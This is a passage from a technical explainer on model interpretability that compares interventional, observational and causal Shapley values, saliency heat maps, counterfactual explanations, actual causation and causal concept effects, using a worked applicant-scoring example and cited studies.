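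$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup i) - v(S)\big]$$

For two inputs there are only two orders, and the formula reduces to

$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(C) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(C,E) - v(E)\big]$$

with the same formula for $\phi_E$ when $C$ and $E$ change places. The shares always add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one, here 1.5. For Ben, $v(\varnothing) = 0$ and $v(C,E) = 1.5$ whatever we do. The dispute is about $v(C)$ and $v(E)$, the average prediction when one input is known and the other is missing, because there are at least three ways to fill in the missing one.

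The *interventional* version draws it from all applicants, regardless of the known value. If only Ben's training is known, code activity averages 0 and $v(C) = 0.5$. If only his code activity is known, $v(E) = 1$. Then

$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 - 1) = 0.50, \qquad \phi_E = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 - 0.5) = 1.00.$$

For any linear model this simplifies to the input's weight times its distance from the average.

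The *observational* version draws the missing input from applicants who share the known value. Applicants with $C = 1$ have an average code activity of 1, so $v(C) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. Applicants with $E = 2$ have an average training of 2/3, so $v(E) = \tfrac{1}{3} + 1 = \tfrac{4}{3}$. Then

$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{3}{2} - \tfrac{4}{3}\right) = \tfrac{7}{12} \approx 0.58, \qquad \phi_E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{3}{2} - 1\right) = \tfrac{11}{12} \approx 0.92.$$

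The *causal* version sets the known quantity in the real world and lets the other respond. Giving people one unit of training raises their average code activity to 1, so $v(C) = 1$. Setting their code activity to 2 does nothing to their training, so $v(E) = 1$. Then

$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 - 1) = 0.75, \qquad \phi_E = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 - 1) = 0.75.$$

| Version | Training | Code activity | Question it answers |
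|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.50 | 1.00 | How much does each number on Ben's form move his score away from the average? |
| Observational | 0.58 | 0.92 | How much does learning each number change what we expect his score to be? |
| Causal | 0.75 | 0.75 | How much would setting each real quantity change the expected score, including through its effects on the other? |

The terminology is easy to misread because many papers say "marginal" for interventional and "conditional" for observational, and because "interventional" here refers only to intervening on the program's inputs. Papers also disagree about which version is the default. The SHAP tool began in 2017 with the observational definition but approximated it with the interventional calculation, which was easier. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the interventional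 version now dominates both research and the common software. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, calls the observational version standard. Anyone who reports Shapley values should therefore say which kind they are.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is right and the definition is wrong. In a version of their main example, a form has two boxes, "has a degree" and "gives a graduation year". Each is 0 or 1, the two always agree, and half of all applicants tick both. The network returns the value of the first box and ignores the second. For an applicant who ticks both, the prediction is 1/2 above average. The observational version gives 1/4 to each box, because the value of the first can be inferred from the second. The interventional version gives the whole 1/2 to the first box, which is the right answer if the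 question is what the network responds to.

Their experiments add less than the example does. They used linear models and measured how far each version's values fell from the input's weight times its distance from the average. For a linear model, that product is the interventional Shapley value. The experiments therefore confirm that the software computes this value well, but someone who wanted the observational value would have no reason to accept the benchmark.

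Heskes, Claassen and colleagues think the interventional version leaves out too much (*Causal Shapley Values*, 2020). They trained a model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from the date and the weather, then compared an October day and a December day in 2012, both about 13 degrees. The model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The interventional values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. But season affects temperature, and 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. The causal values credited both season and temperature, so they explained the two days differently.

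This version requires more knowledge, because the user has to supply at least a partial causal ordering of the inputs and say whether inputs in the same group share a common cause or affect one another. In the fourth world described earlier, in which skilled people seek out training, giving someone training would not change their code activity. Then $v(C)$ would be 0.5 and Ben's causal values would be 0.50 and 1.00, but his interventional and observational values would stay the same.

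Even with the right diagram, one must still choose whether to average over both orders or always let causes join before their effects. The second option gives Ben's training 1.00 and his code activity 0.50. Heskes and colleagues think people may prefer it when events have a clear order in time, but they show that it is unstable. For a network that detects whether exactly one of two independent switches is on, each switch gets 1/4. Declaring that the first switch comes before the second, even with no effect on it, changes the shares to 0 and 1/2. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) objects that the cause's share no longer depends on the effect's value. In Ben's case, training would get 1.00 whether his code activity was 2 or 20.

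*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) distinguishes two questions that can guide the choice between interventional and causal Shapley values, "Why did my model predict a person has cancer?" and "What caused my model to predict a person has cancer?" Suppose a gene makes people more likely to smoke, and the model's prediction depends only on smoking. Interventional values answer the first question and assign the gene no credit, while causal values answer the second and assign it some.

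All three versions divide up $f$ and give code activity at least half of the credit, but none of them explains what made Ben skilled. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) divides up the outcome instead, by replacing the average prediction with the average of $Y$ under an intervention. In the original world, setting training to 1 raises average skill to 1 and setting code activity doesn't change it, so the values are 1 for training and 0 for code activity. They add up to 1, not 1.5, because the half unit that Ben's code activity adds to his score comes from what it reveals about him, not from any effect on his skill. In the world where publishing builds skill, the same calculation gives 0.75 for each. Confusingly, some papers call these causal Shapley values too.

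An input can even get the largest share without being a cause or an effect of the outcome. In *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, Ma and Tourani (2020) construct a case with three independent causes that each affect both the outcome $T$ and another variable $S$. They divide the accuracy of a linear regression, measured by the share of variance it explains, among its inputs. $S$ gets 0.255 and each true cause gets 0.165, because $S$ alone summarizes all three causes well. Yet removing $S$ from the full model does not reduce its accuracy.

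### The experiments behind the dispute

The dispute gets its usual name from Chen, Janizek and colleagues' 2020 paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They argued that neither the interventional nor the observational version is right in general, and ran three experiments with linear or logistic models to show where each is useful.

Chen and colleagues first used health survey data on 25,535 Americans to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). BMI received no credit under the interventional values but some under the observational values. Adding it to the list of inputs being scored also shrank the other inputs' observational shares, although the model was the same. Chen and colleagues think observational values could help detect bias, since a model can depend on a sensitive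 attribute through other inputs even after its developers have removed that attribute. They acknowledge that simply checking correlations would also reveal such stand-ins.

In the second experiment, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time from the top down. The predicted odds of default fell much further when the ranking used interventional Shapley values.

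This result was nearly guaranteed because, in a model that is linear in the log odds, setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly that feature's interventional Shapley value, as Chen and colleagues' explanation implies. The experiment shows that the interventional version identifies the inputs that change the model's score, but not that an applicant can change one feature while the others stay the same, or that following the advice makes an applicant more likely to repay.

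The third experiment favours the observational version. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by summing their values and adding noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one at every position in the list, and both did better than chance. When genes are correlated, a Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, which may include a true cause. The observational version still gives a dropped gene some credit.

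Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads weight over correlated inputs, and used interventional values. This recovered about as many genes as the observational calculation and took seconds instead of six hours.

Observational values are "true to the data" in the sense that they reflect its associations, so this result doesn't show that they find causes in general. In the simulation, every gene came before the response and no hidden variable affected both, so the only misleading genes were those correlated with a true cause. If the response had switched on some genes, observational values would have ranked those highly too. Ben's code activity gets an observational value of 0.92, more than his training, although code activity does nothing for skill.

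### Inputs that could never occur

Computing interventional values, partial dependence or average causal effects requires running the network on combinations of inputs that may never occur together. For example, a program might combine one applicant's three years of experience with another applicant's age of 16. Training does not constrain the network's output for such inputs, but the average still includes it.

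The form with the two boxes shows how much damage this can do. The boxes always agree, so the data contain only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Suppose that several networks all return 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and therefore make the same prediction for every real applicant. For an applicant with both boxes ticked, the interventional share of the degree box works out to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}\big[f(1,0) - f(0,1)\big]$$

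and the graduation year gets the rest of the 1/2. The term in brackets involves only forms that nobody submits:

| $f(1,0)$ | $f(0,1)$ | Degree | Graduation year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 2.5 | −2 |

Critics object to results like the one in the last row. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, reports Aas, Jullum and Løland's complaint that interventional values can be implausibly large for highly correlated features. The first two rows are worse in one respect, because they look reasonable. A company that wanted to hide its use of a sensitive attribute could train its network to respond to a correlated input on impossible forms, and the sensitive attribute would then get no credit. The observational version gives 1/4 to each box in all three cases because it uses only real combinations.

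Defenders of the interventional version can reply that the three networks are different functions, so their explanations should differ too. This is a good reply for an auditor who suspects that unusual inputs will occur in use. It is much weaker when the impossible combinations will never occur, because the explanation then depends on behaviour that has no consequences. The range of realistic inputs may also change between training and deployment, a problem with the reference distribution that comes up again later.

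The observational version avoids impossible combinations of inputs but credits inputs that the network ignores. It also requires an estimate of how the missing inputs are distributed given the known ones. Researchers have estimated this distribution with normal distributions, autoencoders and, more recently, foundation models for tables. Errors in these estimates become errors in the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a compromise that keeps the interventional quantity but averages only over realistic combinations of inputs.

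Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent quantities, for which the interventional and observational versions agree. This is easy for the applicants. Let $D = E - C$ be the code activity beyond what training predicts. It is independent of $C$, and the same network becomes $f = C + 0.5\,D$. Ben has $C = 1$ and $D = 1$, so training gets 1 and extra code activity gets 0.5 under either version. But the explanation now refers to a quantity that isn't on the form. Finding independent factors behind more complex inputs, such as the pixels of an image, is itself a research problem.

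People may prefer explanations that rely on more impossible combinations of inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested several Shapley versions with professional analysts, who rated the one that draws each missing input separately as the clearest. Drawing inputs separately breaks even the links among the missing inputs, so this version produces more impossible combinations than the ordinary interventional version.

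Similar problems affect methods that search for a change to the input that changes the prediction, and experiments that put a network into internal states it would never reach by itself.

### Salient features and informative features

Images have too many pixels for exact Shapley values to be practical to compute. Practitioners instead use faster methods based on gradients, or on passing the output's score backwards through the network, and display the result as a heat map. In one well-known success, researchers applied one of these methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), to a classifier that recognized horses. LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly on the horse pictures, and the researchers concluded that the classifier had learned to rely on the watermark.

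In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanation methods highlight a watermark even when it doesn't help predict the label. They took 4,800 photos of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three training sets. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos, so it helped predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help, and the third had no watermarks. They trained image classifiers on each set and applied five popular explanation methods to the same test photos with and without the watermark.

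The classifiers differed in how much they relied on the watermark. Those trained with the informative watermark scored 0.92 on similar photos, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Those trained with the useless watermark scored about 0.89 on every test set. The heat maps hardly reflected this difference. In all three groups, the watermarked area received roughly twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. Whether the test photo had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or useless in training explained 2% or 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use any classifier, produced similar pictures.

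A second experiment, with 30,000 photos of animals and vehicles, changed the brightness of whole images. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in bright images than in dark ones, whatever the classifier had learned. The exception was deconvolution, which also passes signals backwards through the network.

The formulas may be part of the reason. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. If the baseline is zero and zero means black, a bright pixel gets a large multiplier and a black pixel gets a multiplier of zero. This fits another of Clark and colleagues' results. When they reversed the encoding so that dark pixels had the high numbers, the watermark's importance fell instead of rising for two of the methods. It also fell for integrated gradients in two of the three training conditions. Ben's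 interventional values have the same property. The network weights his two inputs equally, but code activity gets twice the credit because it is twice as far from the average.

Some of the importance may also be correct as a claim about the model. A classifier trained without watermarks can still react to one, and the scores of those classifiers did drop slightly when watermarks appeared. A network may also use an input that carries no information about the outcome by itself. Suppose the company's form recorded exactly how much each applicant likes publishing, $N_E$. This is unrelated to skill, but the best predictor would be $E - N_E$, which equals skill, so the network would give $N_E$ a weight of $-1$. Clark and colleagues call such inputs suppressors, and the useless watermark could have been one if the classifiers learned to subtract it from the animal underneath. Neither possibility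 explains why the heat maps were so similar for classifiers that relied on the watermark as a clue and classifiers that did not.

The study tested one standard type of image network, with every method at its default settings. It did not test interventional Shapley values computed directly on a table with a few columns, so its results shouldn't be used to judge them. But it does undermine the inference from "the heat map highlights the watermark" to "the classifier learned to use the watermark as a clue". Judging by Clark and colleagues' accuracy figures, a better way to test a suspected feature is to add it to or remove it from test images and see how the predictions change.

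## Finding the changes that would have altered a prediction

Suppose the company interviews everyone who scores at least 2. Dana scores 2 and gets an interview, while Ben scores 1.5 and doesn't. Shapley values divide his 1.5 between training and code activity, but he would probably rather know what would have raised it to 2. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that gets the other decision. For Ben, one such input has the same training and a code activity of 3 instead of 2.

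### The nearest input with a different prediction

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave these explanations their standard form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. For an input $x$ and a desired prediction $y'$, they look for the closest input that gets it:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two inputs. To solve this for a network, they replace the constraint with a penalty:

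$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Wachter and colleagues solve for $x'$, increase $\lambda$, and repeat until the prediction is close enough to the target. This is much like training, except that it adjusts the input instead of the weights, so the same optimization software works for both. The search can get stuck at an input that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so they start from several random points and keep the best result.

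Every form on which training and code activity add up to 4 gets a score of 2. Which of these is nearest to Ben's form depends on $d$:

| Distance to minimize | Training | Code activity |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum of squared changes, in standard deviations | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Sum of absolute changes, each divided by the input's median absolute deviation | 1 | 3 |

The last row uses the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of an input's values from their median, so a few extreme applicants hardly affect it. Adding up absolute changes tends to produce answers that alter only a few inputs, and such answers are easier to communicate. One unit of either input raises Ben's score equally, but code activity varies more among applicants, so a one-unit change in it counts as smaller. With this distance, the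 nearest form is the one Dana submitted.

Wachter and colleagues show that a poorly chosen distance can produce impossible values. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search mostly changed the grade-point average, because its range is much smaller than that of the exam score. It also gave race values such as 0.3 and −1.0, although race was coded as 0 or 1. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the search gave one student a grade-point average of −1.6 and another 8.4. With the recommended distance, the changes were sensible, such as an exam score of 34 instead of 39.

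For both Black students in the example, the nearest input that altered the prediction also changed their race to white. This is evidence that the network used race, since changing an irrelevant feature would add distance without affecting the prediction. If the nearest input keeps race the same, that is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because a change to other features may have been closer.

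### Many answers to one question

If the company counts how many boxes change, two alternatives tie as the nearest to Ben's form: the same form with one more unit of code activity, or with one more unit of training. More complex models usually have many such alternatives, and whoever provides the explanation can choose among them.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a bank that turns down a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of 25,000. It would have approved a man of the same age, also with a temporary job, who earned 28,000. It would also have approved a 31-year-old woman with a permanent job who earned 26,000. The first alternative changes two features and the second changes three, so a count of changed features favours the first. After the features are rescaled,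 however, the second is closer in straight-line distance, at 1.025 compared with 1.044. A bank that wanted to hide its use of gender could look at both alternatives and then claim that it had always preferred straight-line distance.

Hinns and colleagues tested whether an outside auditor could detect this kind of selection. Detection was difficult even with full access to the procedure, because legitimate choices often affected the usual quality measures more than the cherry-picking did. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures over attempts to detect manipulation afterwards. An auditor who can run the model can also test it more directly by changing only the gender on many applications and checking whether the scores change.

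Some researchers prefer to return several answers. Wachter and colleagues suggest using the different minima they find by starting the search from random points. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes combining several search methods to get a more varied set, so that people can choose by the criteria they care about. This helps if the recipient sees the whole set, but a provider can still leave out answers that would embarrass it.

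### Keeping the answer realistic

The same minimization can produce adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for people to notice but a completely different prediction. A picture altered in this way doesn't help people understand why the network classified the original as it did. Wachter and colleagues suggest that such pictures lie slightly outside the space of real images, and argue that a counterfactual should be a possible input as well as close to the original.

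Later researchers therefore add a plausibility condition. *CounterFlow* (2026) uses a version in which the new input must be common enough among inputs of the desired class:

$$q_{y'}(x') \geq \varepsilon$$

Here $q_{y'}$ is the density of that class and $\varepsilon$ is a minimum that the user sets. Nobody knows the true density, so *CounterFlow* approximates it with a generative model. *GradCFA* (2026) instead measures how far the new input is from its nearest neighbours in the data. It also lets users fix some features or restrict the direction of a change, for example so that a person's age can only increase.

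A plausibility condition excludes unusual inputs, but it contains no information about what causes what. For the applicants, we can calculate the density exactly. The most common form with a score of 2 has a training of 4/3 and a code activity of 8/3. Forms near $(2, 2)$, which Ben would reach by changing only his training, are about 61% as common as forms near $(1, 3)$, which he would reach by changing only his code activity. If the condition required a minimum density between these two values, it would rule out changing training alone and allow changing code activity alone, even though training builds skill.

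Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, prove that staying close to the data requires larger changes for a given model. In their experiments, however, the resulting counterfactuals were more likely to work for other models that predict about equally well. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, found that after they ruled out features that particular people could not change, the remaining options were often less realistic and less likely to reverse the decision.

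### A different form or a different Ben

Even a plausible answer is just another input. It is a correct counterfactual about the network, but usually not about Ben in the sense of a structural causal model, because the search doesn't infer his background conditions or work out how one change in his life would have affected the rest of the form.

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) distinguishes three readings. In the first, we change only the training input and hold code activity at 2, so Ben needs a training of 2. In the second, we ask what would have happened if Ben had really had more training under the same background conditions. His code activity would have risen too, so a training of 1.5 would have been enough. In the third, the analyst chooses which variables to hold fixed and leaves the others to respond. Beckers proves that all three agree when no input causes another.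 When they disagree, he wants the explanation to state which variables it holds fixed and which must go on responding as usual. For example, the figure of 1.5 is wrong if Ben takes the training but stops publishing code.

We can also imagine a different Ben without intervening. In a backtracking counterfactual, the causal equations stay the same, and the background conditions change just enough to produce the different result. If we minimize the sum of squared changes to the three noise terms, Ben's training increases by 1/3 of a unit, his skill by 1/2 and his code activity by 2/3, and his score is then 2. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* recommends considering this approach when someone wants to understand or contest a decision, and interventions when someone wants to predict what an action would do. It notes that the method of Wachter and colleagues uses neither approach, because it keeps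 the other inputs at their old values.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. One use of an explanation is to check records for mistakes, and a typing error in one field does not change the others. They also doubted that companies could build accurate causal models and explain them to the public. These are good reasons when the explanation is used for auditing, and Budde and colleagues also regard counterfactuals without a causal model as mainly useful for that. The reasons are weaker when people act on the explanation, as discussed in a later section.

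### What caused this particular prediction

A person may instead want to know which facts about an applicant caused the decision. Lawyers often use the but-for test, which says that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a standard example in which this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. Her throw fails the but-for test, although nearly everyone would say it broke the bottle.

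Halpern's version of the definition has three conditions. A set of variables $X$ with values $x$ is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. $X = x$ and the outcome both really happened;
2. for some other values $x'$ and some set $W$ of other variables, the outcome would not have happened if $X$ had been $x'$ and the variables in $W$ had kept their actual values;
3. no smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

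The variables in $W$, held at their actual values, are called the contingency. If $W$ is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. Suzy's throw is a cause because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived without her throw. No choice of $W$ makes Billy's throw a cause. The third condition removes irrelevant additions, such as a sneeze that accompanied dropping a lit cigarette.

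A cause can also consist of several events together. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river and a second dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 80, only the first is. If it takes 50, neither is a cause alone, but the two together are. Halpern does not claim that his definition is the only right one. The result can also depend on which variables the model includes. If lightning and a dropped match would each have burned down a forest, the two together are the cause, but adding variables that record how the fire started can make each a cause by itself.

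*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) applies such a definition to a network by treating the network as the causal model and its input features as the possible causes of the prediction. Halpern's contingencies matter only when some features affect others. Otherwise, features that nobody changes keep their values anyway, and the causes are the smallest sets of features whose change would alter the prediction.

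### A loan applicant with linked features

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) studies this case. In its example, a bank's network predicts the risk of default from five yes-or-no features and classifies anyone who scores at least 0.5 as high risk. High income can cause high expenses. High expenses without a high income can cause negative cashflow, and negative cashflow without a guarantor can cause unsecured exposure, meaning debt with nothing to back it.

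One applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. The score is 0.66, so the bank calls the applicant high risk. The causal equations determine what else happens when one feature changes:

| Change | Effect on other features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove high income | High expenses disappear | High risk |
| Remove high expenses | None | Low risk (0.41) |
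| Remove negative cashflow | Unsecured exposure appears | High risk |
| Remove negative cashflow, hold unsecured exposure at "no" | None | Low risk |

High expenses pass the but-for test. Negative cashflow fails the test because removing it introduces a new problem, but it is a cause under the contingency in the last row. High income is not a cause under any contingency.

A search that treats the features as independent would remove the high income and leave the high expenses in place. It would still find the same two causes here, because the applicant remains high risk either way. The results differ for a second applicant, who has neither high income nor negative cashflow but has high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor. In the model, giving this person a high income would also remove the high expenses, and the combined change would make them low risk, so income is a cause by itself.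 The search that assumes independence finds no single cause, only three pairs: income with expenses, income with exposure, and expenses with exposure.

### Searching for every cause

For any proposed cause, each remaining feature can stay at its actual value or follow its causal equation. With 28 features, there are up to $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ combinations of cause and contingency. Halpern proved that even checking whether a single feature is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

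Strobel and colleagues reduce the work by testing many contingencies at once, a strategy known as branch and bound:

1. They take the possible causes in order of size and skip any that contain a cause they have already found.
2. They leave the role of every other feature undecided and calculate a range that must contain all the resulting scores. The calculation passes ranges of values through the causal equations and then through the network.
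3. If the whole range is high risk, no contingency in the group works, and they discard it. If the whole range is low risk, they have found a cause.
4. If the range includes both, they pick one undecided feature, split the group according to its role, and repeat.

For the first loan applicant's income, the initial range of 0.08 to 1.00 is inconclusive, so the search has to split the group. For high expenses, nothing is left to decide, and the range is the single value 0.41. The method finds every minimal cause, with the smallest contingency that reveals it.

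Strobel and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated causal models, with small networks trained on their variables. With a limit of three minutes per case, the method finished every case with up to 28 variables, while trying every combination failed to finish from 22 variables onwards. Of the 115 completed cases, 18.3% had no minimal cause, 13.0% had exactly one and 68.7% had more than one, including nearly 30% with at least 15. Real models may differ from random ones, but these results are a good reason to be suspicious of software that reports "the" cause of a prediction. They also suggest that a complete list of minimal causes will often be too long to read.

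### Food assistance and the meaning of "spurious"

The more realistic test concerns SNAP, the largest food-assistance program in the United States. Strobel and colleagues trained a network on about 30,000 households to predict whether a review would find an error in a household's benefits. The network used ten basic facts, such as whether the household has an elderly member, and ten more that follow from them under the eligibility rules. The households it flagged in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles. The median number of causes per profile was 23 when the researchers included the links between features, and 50 when they treated all 20 features as independent.

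They then repeated the change for each of the 1,118 causes from the independent version, this time letting the ten derived facts update. In 14.9% of cases the household was still flagged, and they call these causes spurious. The label is misleading, because this check is a but-for test. Halpern's second condition allows an analyst to hold all the other features at their actual values, which produces the same inputs that the independent search had tried. All 1,118 therefore meet that condition, and their only possible flaw is that a smaller cause exists. The first loan applicant's negative cashflow would fail the same check, although Strobel and colleagues count it as a cause. The 14.9% measures how often a change no longer alters the prediction once its effects spread through the eligibility rules.

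Using contingencies for such data can also bring back some of the impossible inputs that the causal model was supposed to prevent. Suppose a household has one elderly member and no disabled members. A contingency can remove the elderly member while keeping "has an elderly or disabled member" true, which describes a household that cannot exist.

The causes in this study explain the network's flags, not errors in benefits. The network was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.3% for always predicting "no error".

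All these results assume that the user has supplied a correct causal model of the inputs. For SNAP, federal regulations provide much of that model, though Strobel and colleagues leave out deductions, state waivers and some special households. A bank would have no such rules to consult, and it would need the right equations as well as the right arrows between inputs. In the loan model, background conditions reverse whatever the usual rule gives. Removing the first applicant's negative cashflow therefore creates unsecured exposure, and a high income would remove the second applicant's high expenses, although high income normally causes them. Suppose instead that expenses are high whenever income is high *or* some other circumstance makes them so. The second applicant's form, score and arrows would be the same, but expenses would stay high after a rise in income, and income would no longer be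 a cause of the prediction. To choose between such equations, the bank would have to know what would have happened to this particular applicant, and neither its records nor an experiment that raised people's incomes would generally settle that.

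## Measuring the effect of concepts in text and images

Suppose the company replaces its form with a short personal statement in which applicants describe their training and the code they have published. A network then predicts skill from the statement. The methods described so far would treat each word, or each fragment of a word (a token), as a separate input. Deleting "not" from "I have not published much code" might change the score a lot, but Ben still wouldn't know how much his code activity matters. If he mentions his code in three places, deleting any one mention might change nothing, because the other two remain.

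Pixels are poor units for explaining a prediction, since an image can have millions of them and a single one rarely means anything to a person. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) therefore measure how concepts affect a classifier's predictions. Concepts are properties that people recognize, such as whether a photo contains a car. There are far fewer concepts than combinations of pixels, but a concept is harder to change than a pixel. Removing a car, for example, requires some idea of what the photo would have looked like without it.

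Goyal and colleagues express that idea as a structural causal model of the image $I$:

$$(C_0, \dots, C_k) = h(\varepsilon_C), \qquad I = g(C_0, \dots, C_k, \varepsilon_I)$$

The function $h$ produces the concepts, which may be correlated, and $g$ turns them into an image, with noise accounting for everything else. The network $f$ receives only the image, so a concept can affect the prediction only through $g$. Researchers have full access to $f$ but rarely know $g$. A claim about a concept's effect is still about the model, but unlike a claim about the effect of an input box, it depends on an assumption about how the world produces images or texts.

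### The causal concept effect

For a concept that is either present or absent, Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect as

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)].$$

In their model, the intervention changes $C_0$ and leaves the other concepts unchanged. This is impossible when $C_0$ and another concept exclude each other, as day and night do.

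Without an intervention, comparing the average prediction for images that have the concept with the average for images that don't can misstate the concept's effect. If most photos of bicycles also contain cars, for example, a bicycle detector will give higher scores to photos with cars even if it ignores cars completely. Goyal and colleagues demonstrated this with pictures of a single bar. The network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the bar's colour, red or green. The researchers could redraw any bar in the other colour, so they knew the colour's true effect.

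| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | True concept effect | Comparison of existing images | Estimate from generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

The network in the first row ignores colour. But 60% of the red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of the green ones, so even a network that judged orientation perfectly would give the two groups average scores 0.2 apart. The same error is smaller in the applicant example, where one more unit of code activity is associated with a score 2/3 higher, but raising the activity by one unit adds only 1/2 to the score.

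An average can hide large differences between inputs, so Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define an individual version. Let $x_u$ be a text written in circumstances $u$. The individual effect of changing concept $C$ to $c'$ is

$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_f(x_u, c') = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(C = c', U = u)\big] - f(x_u).$$

This formula doesn't specify whether Ben's statement would also describe more code if he had one more unit of training. As with the form, his score rises by 0.5 if it would not and by 1 if it would. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) recommends holding confounders fixed and letting mediators (concepts that the changed concept affects) respond, unless one wants only the direct effect. Papers use the name "causal concept effect" for both the direct and the total effect,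 which matters when they compare methods.

### Changing a concept in an image

The last column of the table comes from a variational autoencoder, a generative network that Goyal and colleagues trained on images labelled with their class and concept. They gave it the same random code twice, switched only the concept label, and compared the classifier's predictions for the two resulting images. The generator may itself learn correlations from the training images and, for example, add a car whenever it is asked for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that the class itself has a large effect and that a meaningless concept assigned at random has almost none. In their test with coloured digits, the meaningless concept had an estimated effect of 0.003. Estimates that fail either check are unreliable, but those that pass both may still be wrong.

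Image-editing models now make it possible to change a concept by degrees. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, give such a model an instruction like "darken the fur" and increase the strength with which it follows the instruction. This produces a series of images $I_x$, and they average the size of the slope in the prediction along the series:

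$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\nabla_X f(I_X)|\big] = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} |\nabla_x f(I_x)|$$

Comparing only the two ends of the series could miss an effect. For example, an age classifier might guess that a young person is older as their hair turns grey, then younger again when it becomes platinum white. Random variation also produces slopes, so the test shuffles the order of the series 10,000 times and checks whether the real order gives an unusually high score.

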